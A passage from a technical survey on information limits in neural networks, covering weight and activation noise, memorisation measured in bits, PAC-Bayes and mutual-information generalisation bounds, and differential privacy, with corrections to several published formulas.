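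At the same β = 1, a randomly initialised network ended up empty, but the pretrained network of Molchanov and colleagues, which had already memorised its labels, kept them. The β at which the transition occurs therefore depends on where training starts. One could measure this effect by slowly raising β on a memorising network and slowly lowering it on an empty one, recording the total loss in both cases.

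These results suggest that the penalty strongly discourages memorisation, and that it takes a larger penalty to stop the network learning shared patterns. The value β = 1 is well justified for an ideal penalty, but the experiments may agree with it partly because of the choice of noise, starting point and learning rates.

### Information about the labels alone

The full penalty also limits what the weights store about the images. *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues, 2020) limits only the information about the labels, I(w; y|x). The paper studies datasets in which some labels are wrong, a common problem when people label large collections cheaply.

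They first proved that a network with little label information must make errors on noisy training labels. Let r be its expected error rate on N training labels with k classes, and let H(r) be the entropy in bits of a variable with probabilities r and 1 − r. Then

r log₂(k − 1) + H(r) ≥ H(y|x) − I(w; y|x)/N,

where H(y|x) is the uncertainty in one label given its image. The result follows from Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of guessing a variable wrongly to how uncertain the variable remains.

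Suppose 80 per cent of the MNIST labels are replaced by a random wrong digit. If the weights hold no information about the labels, any training method must get at least 80 per cent of the training labels wrong. If they hold 1 bit per image, the minimum falls to 40.5 per cent.

The theorem also gives a lower bound on memorisation from training accuracy. If a network gets half of its fully random ten-class labels right, its weights must hold at least 0.74 bits per label, or about 22,000 bits for 30,000 labels. The bound holds for any training method and needs neither weight noise nor a prior, so it would be a useful check on the score in experiments like those with the small AlexNet.

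To keep the label information low, Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a second network to predict the gradients at the classifier's output from the images alone, and trained the classifier using only these predictions. Random label errors cannot be predicted from the images, so they should have little effect on the updates. A further penalty on the size of the predicted gradients was essential for preventing memorisation.

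| Training method | Test accuracy, MNIST, 80% wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 87.2% |
| Cross-entropy with Gaussian noise on gradients | 85.3% |
| Cross-entropy with Laplace noise on gradients | 74.5% |
| Predicted gradients, best version | 97.7% |

On CIFAR-10 with 60 per cent of the labels wrong, the best version raised test accuracy from 69.0 to 82.9 per cent. That version started the second network from a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

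Adding noise to the gradients gave worse results in this test. Noise removes useful and useless information alike unless another part of the training directs it at the useless information. In weight-noise methods, the learned α does this by giving less noise to weights that help many predictions.

The method works better in experiments than its theory guarantees. The label information in the updates is zero only if the second network doesn't depend on the labels, but training that network requires gradients computed from the labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues also use the formula for a Gaussian channel to derive a cap on this information, based on the noise in the predicted gradients. But the best MNIST result came from a version without this noise, for which the cap is infinite. As with the deleted neurons, a method can prevent memorisation for reasons other than the bound that motivated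 it.

### Counting memorised bits in language models

Recent studies measure memorisation from a network's predictions rather than from the precision of its weights. They calculate how many bits a trained model saves when it is used to encode random data, since any saving must come from memorised information. For N random labels from ten classes, the memorised amount is N log₂ 10 minus the total training loss in bits. Morris and colleagues measured this amount on datasets of many sizes and took the largest value as the model's capacity.

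| Model | Random data | Bits per parameter | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style models, trained from scratch at 32-bit precision | Tokens | 3.83 | Morris and colleagues |
| Small Transformers with two layers | Labels | 0.785 | *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) also cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which Allen-Zhu and Li obtained using invented facts. These values depend on the architecture, the data and the training.

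The code-length measure and the information penalty approach the true amount from opposite sides. For random labels, the decomposition of the cross-entropy gives, on average over datasets,

N ln 10 − training loss ≤ I(w; y|x) ≤ I(w; D) ≤ KL(q(w|D) ‖ p(w)).

The code length excludes anything in the weights that does not improve the predictions. The penalty also includes information about the images and the mismatch between the prior and the weights. If both were measured on the same network, the information about its labels would lie between them. For 30,000 perfectly fitted labels, the code length is 69,078 nats, and the penalty, with a proper prior, is probably much larger.

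A model's capacity is also different from the amount it stores during training. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, some models had more than enough capacity to memorise a set of modular divisions, but learned the general rule without memorising first. Only larger models consistently memorised first, starting at roughly the size where fitting random labels became faster than learning the rule.

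*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied the code-length measure to fine-tuning. On a model of 2.2 million parameters, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter, while a LoRA adapter of rank 16 stored 3.40 bits per trainable parameter and one of rank 1 stored 2.39. The amount stored per parameter also depended on which layers had the adapters. With about 37,000 trainable parameters, adapters on the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, compared with 2.03 for adapters on the attention layers.

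A further experiment compared two ways of training a 500-million-parameter language model on 2,000 three-digit additions. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the correct answers, while GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards the model for generating correct answers itself. Both reached about 94 per cent accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to the training examples and GRPO about 57, after subtracting the result for models trained on other additions.

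The difference was greater for secrets planted in another task. A random two-digit code contains 6.6 bits of information. When a code appeared four times in the training set, supervised fine-tuning stored 5.4 of those bits on average. GRPO stored none, because the model seldom produced the code and so seldom received a reward for it. Choosing a different training objective can therefore reduce memorisation without adding noise to the weights, at least for facts that the model would not guess.

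These measurements also show that poor training can easily look like a limit on information. None of the following runs had an information penalty. On the small base model, the adapters and the fully fine-tuned model had stored 14 to 34 per cent less after 16,000 steps than after 256,000. When Tan and colleagues gave a rank-1 adapter on the 500-million-parameter model 3,200 random sequences, it stored 2.22 bits per parameter, but with 6,400 sequences the measured amount was zero. Attention adapters on the same model stored 0.53 bits per parameter at a learning rate of 0.001 and nothing at 0.003.

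## What a limit on the information guarantees about new data and about privacy

A network whose weights hold little information about its training set should do nearly as well on new data as on that set. Several theorems give a numerical limit on the test loss based on this idea, and the KL term of the information penalty appears directly in them. Protecting the privacy of one person's record in the training set requires a different kind of guarantee.

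### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") bounds the loss of a network that draws its weights at random from q(w|D). Achille and Soatto use a version that McAllester (2013) proves in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*:

test loss ≤ [training loss + (λ L_max/N) · KL(q(w|D) ‖ p(w))] / (1 − 1/(2λ)).

- The training loss is the mean loss per training example, and the test loss is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. Both are averages over the noisy weights.
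- N is the number of training examples, and L_max is the largest loss that one example can have.
- p(w) is the prior and λ is any number above ½. One must fix both before seeing the training data.

In this form the bound holds in expectation, meaning that it limits the average test loss over many training sets when the training loss and the KL divergence are also averaged. A second form holds with high probability. It adds ln(1/δ) to the KL divergence, and is then true of the actual network for at least a fraction 1 − δ of training sets. At δ = 0.05 the added term is only 3.0 nats. Achille and Soatto state the first form but cite McAllester's theorem for the second, and Achille and colleagues later give both.

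The high-probability form uses the KL divergence from a single training run directly, so it still holds when that divergence is lower than I(w; D).

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so Achille and Soatto suggest clipping it at the level of chance, which is ln 10 for ten classes. Multiplying the bracket by N then gives the usual training loss with β = λ L_max. Since λ must exceed ½, β must exceed ½ ln 10 ≈ 1.15 for ten classes. Training at β = 1 therefore doesn't minimise any bound of this form, although the bound still holds for the resulting network.

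### A worked example

Take 50,000 training examples, ten classes, a mean training loss of 0.05 nats and λ = 1. The denominator is ½, which doubles the bracket. A KL divergence of 5,000 nats gives

2 × (0.05 + 2.303 × 5,000/50,000) = 0.56 nats,

and a KL divergence of 50,000 nats gives

2 × (0.05 + 2.303) = 4.71 nats.

The clipped loss can never exceed 2.30 nats, the loss of uniform guessing, so the second bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true of every network. With these numbers, the bound falls below 2.30 nats only if the KL divergence is below about 23,900 nats. Under a proper log-uniform prior of length 20, each log-normal weight with 10 per cent noise adds 4.57 nats to the divergence. About 5,200 such weights would reach the limit, and the small AlexNet in the random-label experiments has 1.39 million weights.

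Even a loss of 0.56 nats allows an error rate as high as 81 per cent. When a network picks the wrong label, it gives the right one a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that example is at least 0.69 nats, and 0.56/0.69 is 0.81. It is better to apply the theorem directly to errors, with L_max = 1. If the noisy network gets 1 per cent of its training labels wrong, a KL divergence of 5,000 nats limits the test error to 22 per cent.

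### The mutual-information bound

Xu and Raginsky bound the gap between test and training loss by the mutual information itself. For a loss between 0 and L_max, the main theorem of *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* becomes

|average test loss − average training loss| ≤ L_max √(I(w; D)/(2N)).

The general version replaces L_max/2 with a number σ that describes how widely the loss varies, so it also covers some unbounded losses. The theorem holds in expectation over training sets and the randomness of training. The average KL divergence is at least I(w; D), so the bound still holds if we replace I(w; D) with that average.

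The table compares this with McAllester's bound and a tighter PAC-Bayes bound by Langford and Seeger. Langford and Seeger's bound uses the training and test losses, each divided by L_max, as the probabilities of heads for two biased coins, and limits the KL divergence between the coins to (KL + ln(N/δ))/(N − 1). Here δ = 0.05.

| KL divergence (nats) | McAllester, λ = 1 | Xu and Raginsky | Langford and Seeger |
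|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 50,000 | 4.71 | 1.68 | 1.55 |

So the failure at 50,000 nats comes partly from the simple form of McAllester's bound. The other two bounds still guarantee better results than guessing at that value, but not by enough to be very useful.

Xu and Raginsky also prove a high-probability version, but its bound divides the information by δ. With 5,000 nats and δ = 0.05, it allows a gap of 4.6 nats, which is vacuous. Mutual information is an average over datasets, so a procedure with a low average may still store far more from a few of them. PAC-Bayes adds only a ln(1/δ) term because it uses the KL divergence for the dataset at hand.

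### What the prior has to do

The full log-uniform prior has an infinite constant, which makes the bound infinite, as Achille and Soatto concede. Dropping the constant doesn't help, because the remaining score can be negative, and the formula could then give a negative upper bound on the test loss, which can't be below zero.

A log-uniform prior truncated to an interval chosen before seeing the data gives a finite bound, but the bound may be too loose to be useful. If every weight of the small AlexNet had 10 per cent noise, the KL divergence under a prior with an interval of length 20 would be 6.4 million nats, and McAllester's bound on the loss would be 585 nats.

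The problem arises partly because this prior counts a weight's precision as information whether or not the precision came from the data. A weight that training never moved from its random starting value still counts as 4.57 nats at 10 per cent noise.

Removing most of a network's weights can still leave the bound on its error rate too high to be useful. McAllester's tutorial includes a bound for sparse networks that grows with the number of bits needed to describe the position and value of each remaining weight. Molchanov and colleagues pruned LeNet-300-100 from 266,000 weights to about 3,900. With 8 bits per value, describing the remaining positions and values takes about 70,000 nats, more than one nat for each of the 60,000 MNIST training images. Even without any training errors, the bound on the error rate would be above 100 per cent.

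### The first useful bounds for large networks

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, avoided penalizing weights for staying at their initial values by centring a Gaussian prior on the random initial weights. This prior is valid because the initial weights are independent of the data. The penalty depends on how far training moves each weight and how much the weight's noise differs from the prior's.

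Dziugaite and Roy (2017) first trained fully connected networks in the ordinary way to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 MNIST images. They then added Gaussian noise to every weight and used gradient descent to adjust the weights and the amount of noise on each one, minimising a PAC-Bayes bound. A flat minimum tolerates more noise, and more noise lowers the KL divergence in the bound.

They also chose the prior's variance after seeing the data, but from a grid fixed beforehand, and added a penalty to the bound to account for the choice. At their starting variance of e⁻⁶, the penalty is about 12 nats, which is small when all the weights share one variance. Fitting a separate variance to each weight, as the empirical-Bayes version of variational dropout does, would add about that much per weight.

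| Network and labels | Weights | KL divergence (nats) | Test error of noisy network | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 600 units, true labels | 471,000 | 5,144 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Two layers of 1,200 units, true labels | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.3% | vacuous |

Each bound holds with 96.5 per cent probability. The KL divergence is about 0.01 nats per weight in the first network and 0.004 in the second, so these distributions stay very close to the prior.

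With random labels, the noisy network got 11 per cent of its training labels wrong. By Fano's inequality, that accuracy requires at least about 19,000 nats of information about the labels. The KL divergence was more than ten times this minimum. Dziugaite and Roy had hoped that minimising the bound would remove the memorised labels from the network, raising the training error to nearly 50 per cent and lowering the KL divergence to nearly zero, but it didn't.

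With true labels, testing on held-out images gives a bound of about 3 per cent, far better than the PAC-Bayes bound of 16 per cent. The PAC-Bayes bound is useful because it needs no held-out data and helps explain good performance by linking it to a property of the trained weights. It applies to the noisy network, not to the one with weights fixed at the centres.

### Bounds for language models

Recent bounds for language models mostly use compression instead of noise. If a prior gives each network a probability of 2^(−L), where L is the network's description length in bits, the KL divergence for a single trained network is L ln 2. The network can then have fixed weights.

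Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply this to models that classify another model's answers as safe or unsafe. They start from an existing safety model and train a small adapter, so the description only has to cover the adapter. The smallest version of their method, LoRA-GT, trains one number per layer, rounds it to 2 bits and uses a single 16-bit scale for all layers. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, the description is 80 bits long.

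On BeaverTails, a dataset with about 300,000 labelled answers, LoRA-GT gave upper bounds of 16.9 to 22.6 per cent on the error rate across five models, with 95 per cent confidence. These bounds are similar to those of Dziugaite and Roy but much closer to the true error. With an 80-bit description and 300,000 examples, the complexity term adds about one percentage point, so nearly all of the bound is the judge's error on the training data.

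The bound is looser for small datasets. On Egida, the smallest dataset with 792 examples, an 80-bit judge that made no training errors would have an error bound of about 8 per cent. Ordinary LoRA adapters, which took between 0.8 and 28 million bits on BeaverTails, gave vacuous bounds on every dataset. But they were more accurate than LoRA-GT, whose test error on BeaverTails was 2.1 to 6.7 points higher.

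*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the best bounds for whole language models with billions of parameters. In this method, a student model generates candidate texts, and a teacher trained on real data selects which ones the student trains on. Anyone with the student's starting point and the list of selections can rebuild the student exactly. Each selection takes few bits to encode when the student and teacher nearly agree, so the encoded selections can be much shorter than the list of weights.

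The code comes to nearly 1 bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio. The previous best bounds, from 2025, came from rounding each weight to 4 bits. In the formula that Qiu and colleagues use, the gap between test and training loss is at most C ln V + √(2C), plus a term for the variance of the loss that we leave out here. C is the description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, and V is the number of possible tokens. For GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, these two terms add up to 0.64 nats per token at 1 bit per parameter and 2.03 at 4 bits.

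The bound also tightens as models grow, because the number of bits per parameter falls. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was tightest after about one pass, because further passes raised the complexity term faster than they lowered the training loss. The guarantee covers the student, an approximate copy of a normally trained model, but not the original model.

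Other recent work also reduces what has to be described. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses only the change that reinforcement learning makes to a pretrained model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies its bound to the choice of a prompt and notes that standard PAC-Bayes bounds on language-model weights are often vacuous. None of these methods uses multiplicative noise or a log-uniform prior.

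### Why low information does not protect a record

Suppose a dataset holds the records of 50,000 people, each with a random six-digit code. A training procedure copies the first person's code into the weights and ignores everything else. The weights then hold 13.8 nats of information about the dataset (ln 1,000,000), an average of 0.0003 nats per person. For a loss between 0 and 2.30 nats, Xu and Raginsky's theorem limits the average gap between test and training loss to 0.03 nats, even though the weights reveal the first person's entire code.

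*Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) shows that measuring the information about single examples improves some bounds on test loss. But mutual information is still an average over possible datasets, while privacy depends on the worst case.

Differential privacy covers that case. A random procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set R of possible outcomes,

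P(A(D) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε P(A(D′) ∈ R) + δ.

One record can then raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. In the example, changing the first person's code reduces the probability of finding the old code in the weights from 1 to 0, so the condition fails for every δ below 1.

Differential privacy does limit the information in the weights. With δ = 0, we can turn any dataset into any other by changing at most N records, and each change alters a probability by a factor of at most e^ε. So KL(q(w|D) ‖ q(w)) is at most Nε. For 50,000 records and ε = 0.1, this bound is 5,000 nats.

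The information penalty gives no such protection, because it doesn't limit how far one record can move the centres of the weights. Suppose changing one record shifts every weight by 1 per cent, and the noise is 10 per cent. The two noisy versions of a single weight differ by a KL divergence of only 0.005 nats, so the change is well hidden. Over a million weights the total is about 5,000 nats, and anyone comparing the two possible records could tell almost with certainty which one the network had seen. If a record can flip a weight's sign, log-normal noise doesn't hide that change at all.

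### Adding a privacy guarantee to variational dropout

To guarantee privacy, the algorithm in *Differentially Private Variational Dropout* (Ermis and Cemgil, 2017) also clips the gradient to a maximum length C at each training step, which limits the influence of any one record. It then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2Cσ to every weight, where the privacy target determines σ.

Here every weight gets the same amount of noise, whatever its use. Ordinary variational dropout instead learns each weight's noise and gives the least to the weights that matter most for the training data, which may be the ones that depend on one unusual record.

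The privacy loss also accumulates, because each step uses the data again. On MNIST, 200 passes in batches of 600 take 20,000 steps. Ermis and Cemgil compared a standard way of adding up the losses with concentrated differential privacy, a tighter method that permits less noise for the same ε. Their network had one layer of 1,000 hidden units and was 97.8 per cent accurate without privacy.

| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Accuracy, standard accounting | Accuracy, tighter accounting | Tighter accounting, no dropout |
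|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,026 | 94.6% | 96.9% | 95.2% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 84.2% | 90.3% | 87.9% |

The accuracy at ε = 10 is close to that of the non-private network, but a factor of 22,026 is a weak guarantee. At ε = 0.1 the guarantee is strong, but the error rate is more than four times as high as without privacy. Better privacy accounting alone raises accuracy by 6 percentage points at ε = 0.1.

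They set δ to 0.00001, which is not very strict for 60,000 training images. A program that published one randomly chosen record 60 per cent of the time would meet the same condition, since each person's chance of exposure would be 0.6/60,000, or 0.00001. Gaussian noise doesn't fail in this way, but δ should still be far below one divided by the number of records.

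## Noise on activations: information dropout and its link to weight noise

A network's weights contain information about its training data, while its activations carry information about the input it is processing. The mutual information I(x; z) between an input x and the activations z of one layer measures how well z identifies x.

The amount of information the weights hold about the dataset can be very different from the amount the activations hold about the input. A network with random, untrained weights holds no information about any dataset, but its activations may determine the input exactly. In a network that has memorised fifty thousand random labels, the last layer may hold no information about an image except its label, which is 2.30 nats for ten classes.

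### When to put the noise on activations

Noise on activations is not a reliable way to prevent memorisation. Suppose we penalise I(x; z) in a layer near the output. Once the earlier layers have computed the label, z needs only 2.30 nats per image, whether the labels are real or random. The lowest possible loss on the training set is the same in both cases, so no penalty weight β can stop the network from fitting random labels while still letting it fit real ones. A penalty on the weights can, because only real labels share patterns.

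Activation noise suits a different aim, which is to make the network ignore parts of the input that don't matter for the task. It can also adapt to each input. The noise on a weight has the same variance for every image, but activation noise can be strong where an image shows background and weak where it shows the object.

The theory behind this is the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999. It looks for a representation z that minimises

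H(y|z) + β I(x; z),

where H(y|z) is the uncertainty about the label y that remains once z is known. Achille and Soatto connect this objective to nuisances, which are variables such as lighting or occlusion that affect the input but are independent of the label. They call z sufficient if it keeps all the information about the label, so that I(z; y) = I(x; y). For a sufficient z and any nuisance n,

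I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y).

The proof starts from the fact that the network computes z from x alone, so z carries no more information about y and n together than about x. This joint information is I(z; n) + I(z; y|n). Because y and n are independent, the second term is at least I(z; y), which equals I(x; y). If an image determines its label among ten equally common classes and z carries 5 nats about the image, it can carry at most 2.70 nats about any one nuisance.

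### How information dropout works

Achille and Soatto introduced information dropout in 2016 as a way to train with this objective. From each input, the network computes both the usual activations f(x) and a noise variance α(x) for each activation. It then passes on

z = ε f(x),

where ln ε is normal with mean 0 and variance α(x), the square of the α in their paper.

The penalty is the KL divergence from the distribution of z for one input to a prior on activations. ReLU outputs are often exactly zero, so the prior gives zero a probability q₀ and is log-uniform over positive values. For an active unit, the derivation is the same as for a log-normal weight, and the penalty is

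−ln √α(x) + C = −½ ln α(x) + C.

An inactive unit stays at zero whatever the noise, so its penalty is fixed at −ln q₀. Ignoring inactive units and constants, the loss is the average over training examples of

−ln p(y|z) − (β/2) Σ ln αⱼ(x).

The published version of this loss has the wrong sign on both terms, so minimising it would reward wrong predictions and remove the noise.

In the experiments, they kept the standard deviation of the noise's logarithm below 0.7, so its variance α(x) was below 0.49. At this limit the multiplier has a variance of 1.03, close to that of dropout at a rate of one half. The mean of the noise is exp(α/2), which reaches 1.28 at the limit, rather than 1 as they describe it. Switching the noise off at test time can therefore make activations up to 22 per cent smaller than their average during training.

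They also divided the penalty by the number of training examples. The penalty is still stronger than this suggests, because a convolutional layer has many activations. The first dropout layer of their CIFAR-10 network has 24,576. If all of them are active, with 50,000 training images and β = 1, raising the noise from 10 per cent to the limit lowers the loss by 0.96 nats per image.

The prior treats the activations as independent, so the penalty also discourages dependence among them. With the best independent prior, the average penalty is I(x; z) + TC(z). The total correlation TC(z) is the KL divergence from the joint distribution of the activations to the product of their marginal distributions, and it is zero only if the activations are independent.

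### The version for softplus units

The softplus function, ln(1 + eᵃ), is a smooth version of the ReLU whose output is always positive. For softplus units, Achille and Soatto use a log-normal prior, under which ln z has mean μ and variance σ². The penalty for one activation is then a divergence between two normal distributions:

KL = [α(x) + (ln f(x) − μ)²]/(2σ²) − ½ ln(α(x)/σ²) − ½.

Their printed formula has μ² in place of (ln f(x) − μ)², which is correct only if f(x) = 1. Vera, Rey Vega and Piantanida (2021) give the correct version in *The Role of Mutual Information in Variational Classifiers*. With μ = 0, σ = 1 and α = 0.01, the correct penalty is 1.81 nats for an activation of 1, 3.10 for an activation of 5 and 4.46 for an activation of 0.1, while the printed formula gives 1.81 for all three.

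This prior is proper, so the penalty is finite and never negative, and we can use it to measure information as well as to train. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) point out in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* that the ReLU version is suitable only for training, because measuring information with it would require the prior's unknown constants. However, their appendix repeats the softplus formula without ln f(x). If they used that version in their measurements, the values they report for information dropout are too low.

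Information dropout includes the variational autoencoder as a special case, since their losses are the same when the task is reconstruction and β = 1. A variational autoencoder compresses an input into a noisy code and reconstructs the input from that code. Achille and Soatto trained autoencoders of three sizes with the usual Gaussian code and with information dropout. For the smallest size, the lower bound on the log-likelihood of test data was −98.8 with the Gaussian code and −100.0 with information dropout. For the other two sizes, the bounds for the two methods differed by at most 0.4.

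### Experiments with information dropout

The first experiment tested whether the noise adapts to the image. Each image was 96 pixels wide and contained one MNIST digit and 21 distracting fragments. Achille and Soatto trained a convolutional network to name the digit and mapped the penalty at each position in the first three dropout layers. At low β, information about both the digit and the distractors passed through. At higher β, the layers removed the distractors once each unit covered enough of the image to tell them from digits. The penalty map alone then showed where the digit was. This evidence comes from maps for a few example images rather than a measurement over the whole test set.

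The second experiment measured invariance more directly. MNIST digits covered parts of CIFAR-10 images, and one network was trained to classify the CIFAR-10 object. A second network was then trained to read the digit from the first network's representation. As β increased, the second network made more errors, while the first made fewer until β became too large. But the second network received the noisy representation, so this does not show that the digit would be unreadable with the noise off. One classifier's failure to read the digit also doesn't prove that the information is absent.

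Achille and Soatto compared information dropout with binary dropout in networks of different sizes. On MNIST, they used fully connected networks with three hidden layers and averaged three runs. Information dropout performed as well as binary dropout or better, with the largest gains in small networks. It also outperformed log-normal noise that had the same variance but did not depend on the input, which suggests that adapting the noise to the input helps. On CIFAR-10, they varied the number of filters in a convolutional network, and information dropout again performed as well as binary dropout or better.

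They argue that a fixed dropout rate wastes capacity that a small network needs, whereas learned noise can shrink. The measured penalties support this. When they reduced the number of filters, the total information passing through a layer changed little, because each remaining unit had less noise and carried more information. The second dropout layer passed less information than the first.

Increasing β in a CIFAR-10 network with a quarter of the usual filters lowered both the test error and the total correlation, until the penalty became so strong that the error rose sharply. The paper's formula for the total correlation omits a factor of ½, which doubles the values but does not change the trend.

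### How weight noise limits information in activations

Noise on weights makes the activations noisy, so it also limits I(x; z). Achille and Soatto derived this limit in 2017 for a layer whose weights all have log-normal noise of the same variance α.

Consider the total of one unit before its non-linear function. For a fixed input x, the noise gives this total a variance of

(exp(α) − 1) Σ ŵᵢ²xᵢ².

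The total also varies because different images produce different inputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero, this variation has a variance of Σ ŵᵢ²E[xᵢ²]. When many inputs contribute similar amounts, Σ ŵᵢ²xᵢ² stays close to its average, which is the same sum. The ratio of signal variance to noise variance is therefore 1/(exp(α) − 1), whatever the values of the weights. By the formula for a Gaussian channel, the unit passes on about

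g(α) = ½ ln[1 + 1/(exp(α) − 1)] = −½ ln(1 − exp(−α))

nats. The noise in different units is independent, so for a layer with d units

I(x; z) + TC(z) ≈ d g(α).

The total correlation appears because several units may carry the same information about x, and adding up each unit's information counts the shared part more than once. The table compares g(α) with the score of a single weight.

| Noise variance α | Information per unit, g(α) (nats) | Score per weight, −½ ln α (nats) |
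|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.01 | −0.69 |

When the noise is weak, the amount of information a unit passes on is about equal to the score of one of its weights, no matter how many weights it has. For example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 units has 100,000 weights. At α = 0.01, the scores of these weights add up to about 230,000 nats, but the 100 outputs together carry at most about 231 nats of information about any one image.

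Two slips in the published result could mislead a reader who wants to use it. It describes g as strictly increasing, but g decreases as α grows and increases with the information in the weights. It also gives the wrong conversion between the two. If Ĩ is the layer's penalty without its constant, then Ĩ = −½ dim(W) ln α, where dim(W) is the number of weights. Hence

α = exp(−2Ĩ/dim(W)),

and the published version omits the 2. For a score of 2.30 nats per weight, the printed formula gives α = 0.1 instead of 0.01, which roughly halves the predicted information per unit.

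Achille and Soatto state both an upper and a lower bound but prove only the upper one. The lower bound also requires inputs with mean zero, which ReLUs do not produce. If each input is the ReLU of a standard normal variable, its variance is only 68 per cent of its mean square, and at α = 1 a unit passes on 0.17 nats instead of 0.23. The Gaussian approximation also becomes poor when log-normal noise is strong.

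The limit applies only if the network draws new noise for each input and nobody who examines z knows the noise. It does not apply to a network that uses the centres of its weights at test time.

### The bound for several layers

In a chain of layers, no layer can restore information that an earlier layer has lost. The final representation therefore carries no more information about the input than the most restrictive layer lets through:

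I(x; z_L) ≤ min over layers of d_k [g(α_k) + 1],

where d_k is the number of outputs of layer k and α_k is its noise variance. The published version uses the number of inputs instead, although the result for one layer concerns its outputs.

The extra 1 covers the error of the approximation for one layer, and it makes the bound much looser. Suppose three layers have 1,000, 100 and 10 outputs, all with α = 1. The limits are about 1,230, 123 and 12.3 nats, so the final representation carries at most 12.3 nats. Without the extra 1, the last limit would be 2.3 nats. Even with infinite noise, the bound does not fall below one nat per output of the smallest layer.

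The bound still supports the qualitative claim that limiting information in the weights leads to invariance. More weight noise lowers the upper limit on I(x; z), so a representation that keeps all the information about the label can hold less information about nuisances. The representation must keep the label information for this argument to work, and enough noise will also destroy that information.

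### Testing invariance under weight noise

Achille and Soatto tested the prediction on MNIST digits partly covered by ten randomly placed squares, each 4 × 4 pixels. The nuisance n was the pattern of squares. They trained a convolutional classifier at several values of β, with noise on the weights of every layer except the first and last. The representation z was the 9,408 numbers output by the last convolutional layer before classification.

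They could not compute I(z; n) directly, so they trained a second network, called a discriminator, to tell real pairs of z and n from randomly matched ones. Let D be the probability it gives to a random match. For a perfect discriminator,

ln[(1 − D)/D] = ln[p(z|n)/p(z)],

and the average of this quantity over real pairs is I(z; n).

As β increased and the information in the weights fell, the estimate of I(z; n) fell too, while the information about the digit stayed constant. The estimate was lower than the theoretical bound but followed a similar curve.

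This agrees with the theory, but they acknowledge that the estimate comes with "no guarantees". A discriminator that learned nothing would always output ½ and give an estimate of zero, however much information z contained. Stronger noise also makes the discriminator's task harder to learn, so a worse discriminator could explain part of the decline. Other errors could make the estimate too high. The classifier used Gaussian noise, whereas the bound assumes log-normal noise.

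They illustrated the same effect with CelebA, a collection of face photographs. They trained a classifier to recognise 40 attributes and a second network to generate a face from the classifier's representation. At low β, the generated face closely matched the original, including the background. At higher β, the hair colour, sex and expression stayed the same, but the background and hairstyle changed. The examples show what one generator could recover, which may be less than the representation contained.

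### Is the information in activations infinite?

In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that training has two phases: layers first gain information about both inputs and labels, then lose information about the inputs that is not needed to predict the labels. They studied these phases in the information plane by plotting I(x; z) against I(z; y) during training.

The main objection is that in an ordinary network without noise, I(x; z) is infinite when the inputs are continuous, for the same reason that exact weights can hold unlimited information. Researchers often bin the activations to get finite values. If the bins are small enough to separate all the images, the estimate is the logarithm of the number of images, or 10.8 nats for 50,000. With larger bins, the estimate depends on bin size and on how closely the activations cluster. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural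 Operators, and their applications* (2026) also stress that finite values on the information plane generally depend on an added choice, such as binning or injected noise.

Noise that is part of the network itself gives this choice a clearer meaning, but Adilova and colleagues proved in 2023 that binary dropout is not enough to make the information finite. With ten units and a dropout rate of one half, all the units stay on in one of every 1,024 draws on average. z is then an exact function of x and carries infinite information about it. Not knowing which units are on removes at most 10 ln 2 ≈ 6.9 nats, so the total is still infinite. For more general patterns of binary dropout, the information is either infinite or zero.

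Continuous noise can keep the information I(x; z) finite. I(x; z) is the entropy of z minus the entropy of z given x. If the activations and the noise have bounded variance, the entropy of z is at most that of a Gaussian with the same variance. For an active unit, the entropy of z given x is the entropy of the noise plus the average of ln|f(x)|. I(x; z) is therefore finite unless the noise can become arbitrarily weak or f(x) is near zero often enough to make this average minus infinity.

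For ReLU networks, Adilova and colleagues rule out the second problem if the inputs have a bounded density over a bounded range. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to smooth functions such as the sigmoid. Near any point where such an activation is zero, its size shrinks no faster than some power of the distance to that point, so the average logarithm of its size stays finite.

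Information dropout satisfies these conditions only if α(x) also has a lower limit. The cap of 0.7 is an upper limit, and the penalty discourages very weak noise but does not prevent it. The finite value also applies only to the network with noise, and turning the noise off makes it infinite again.

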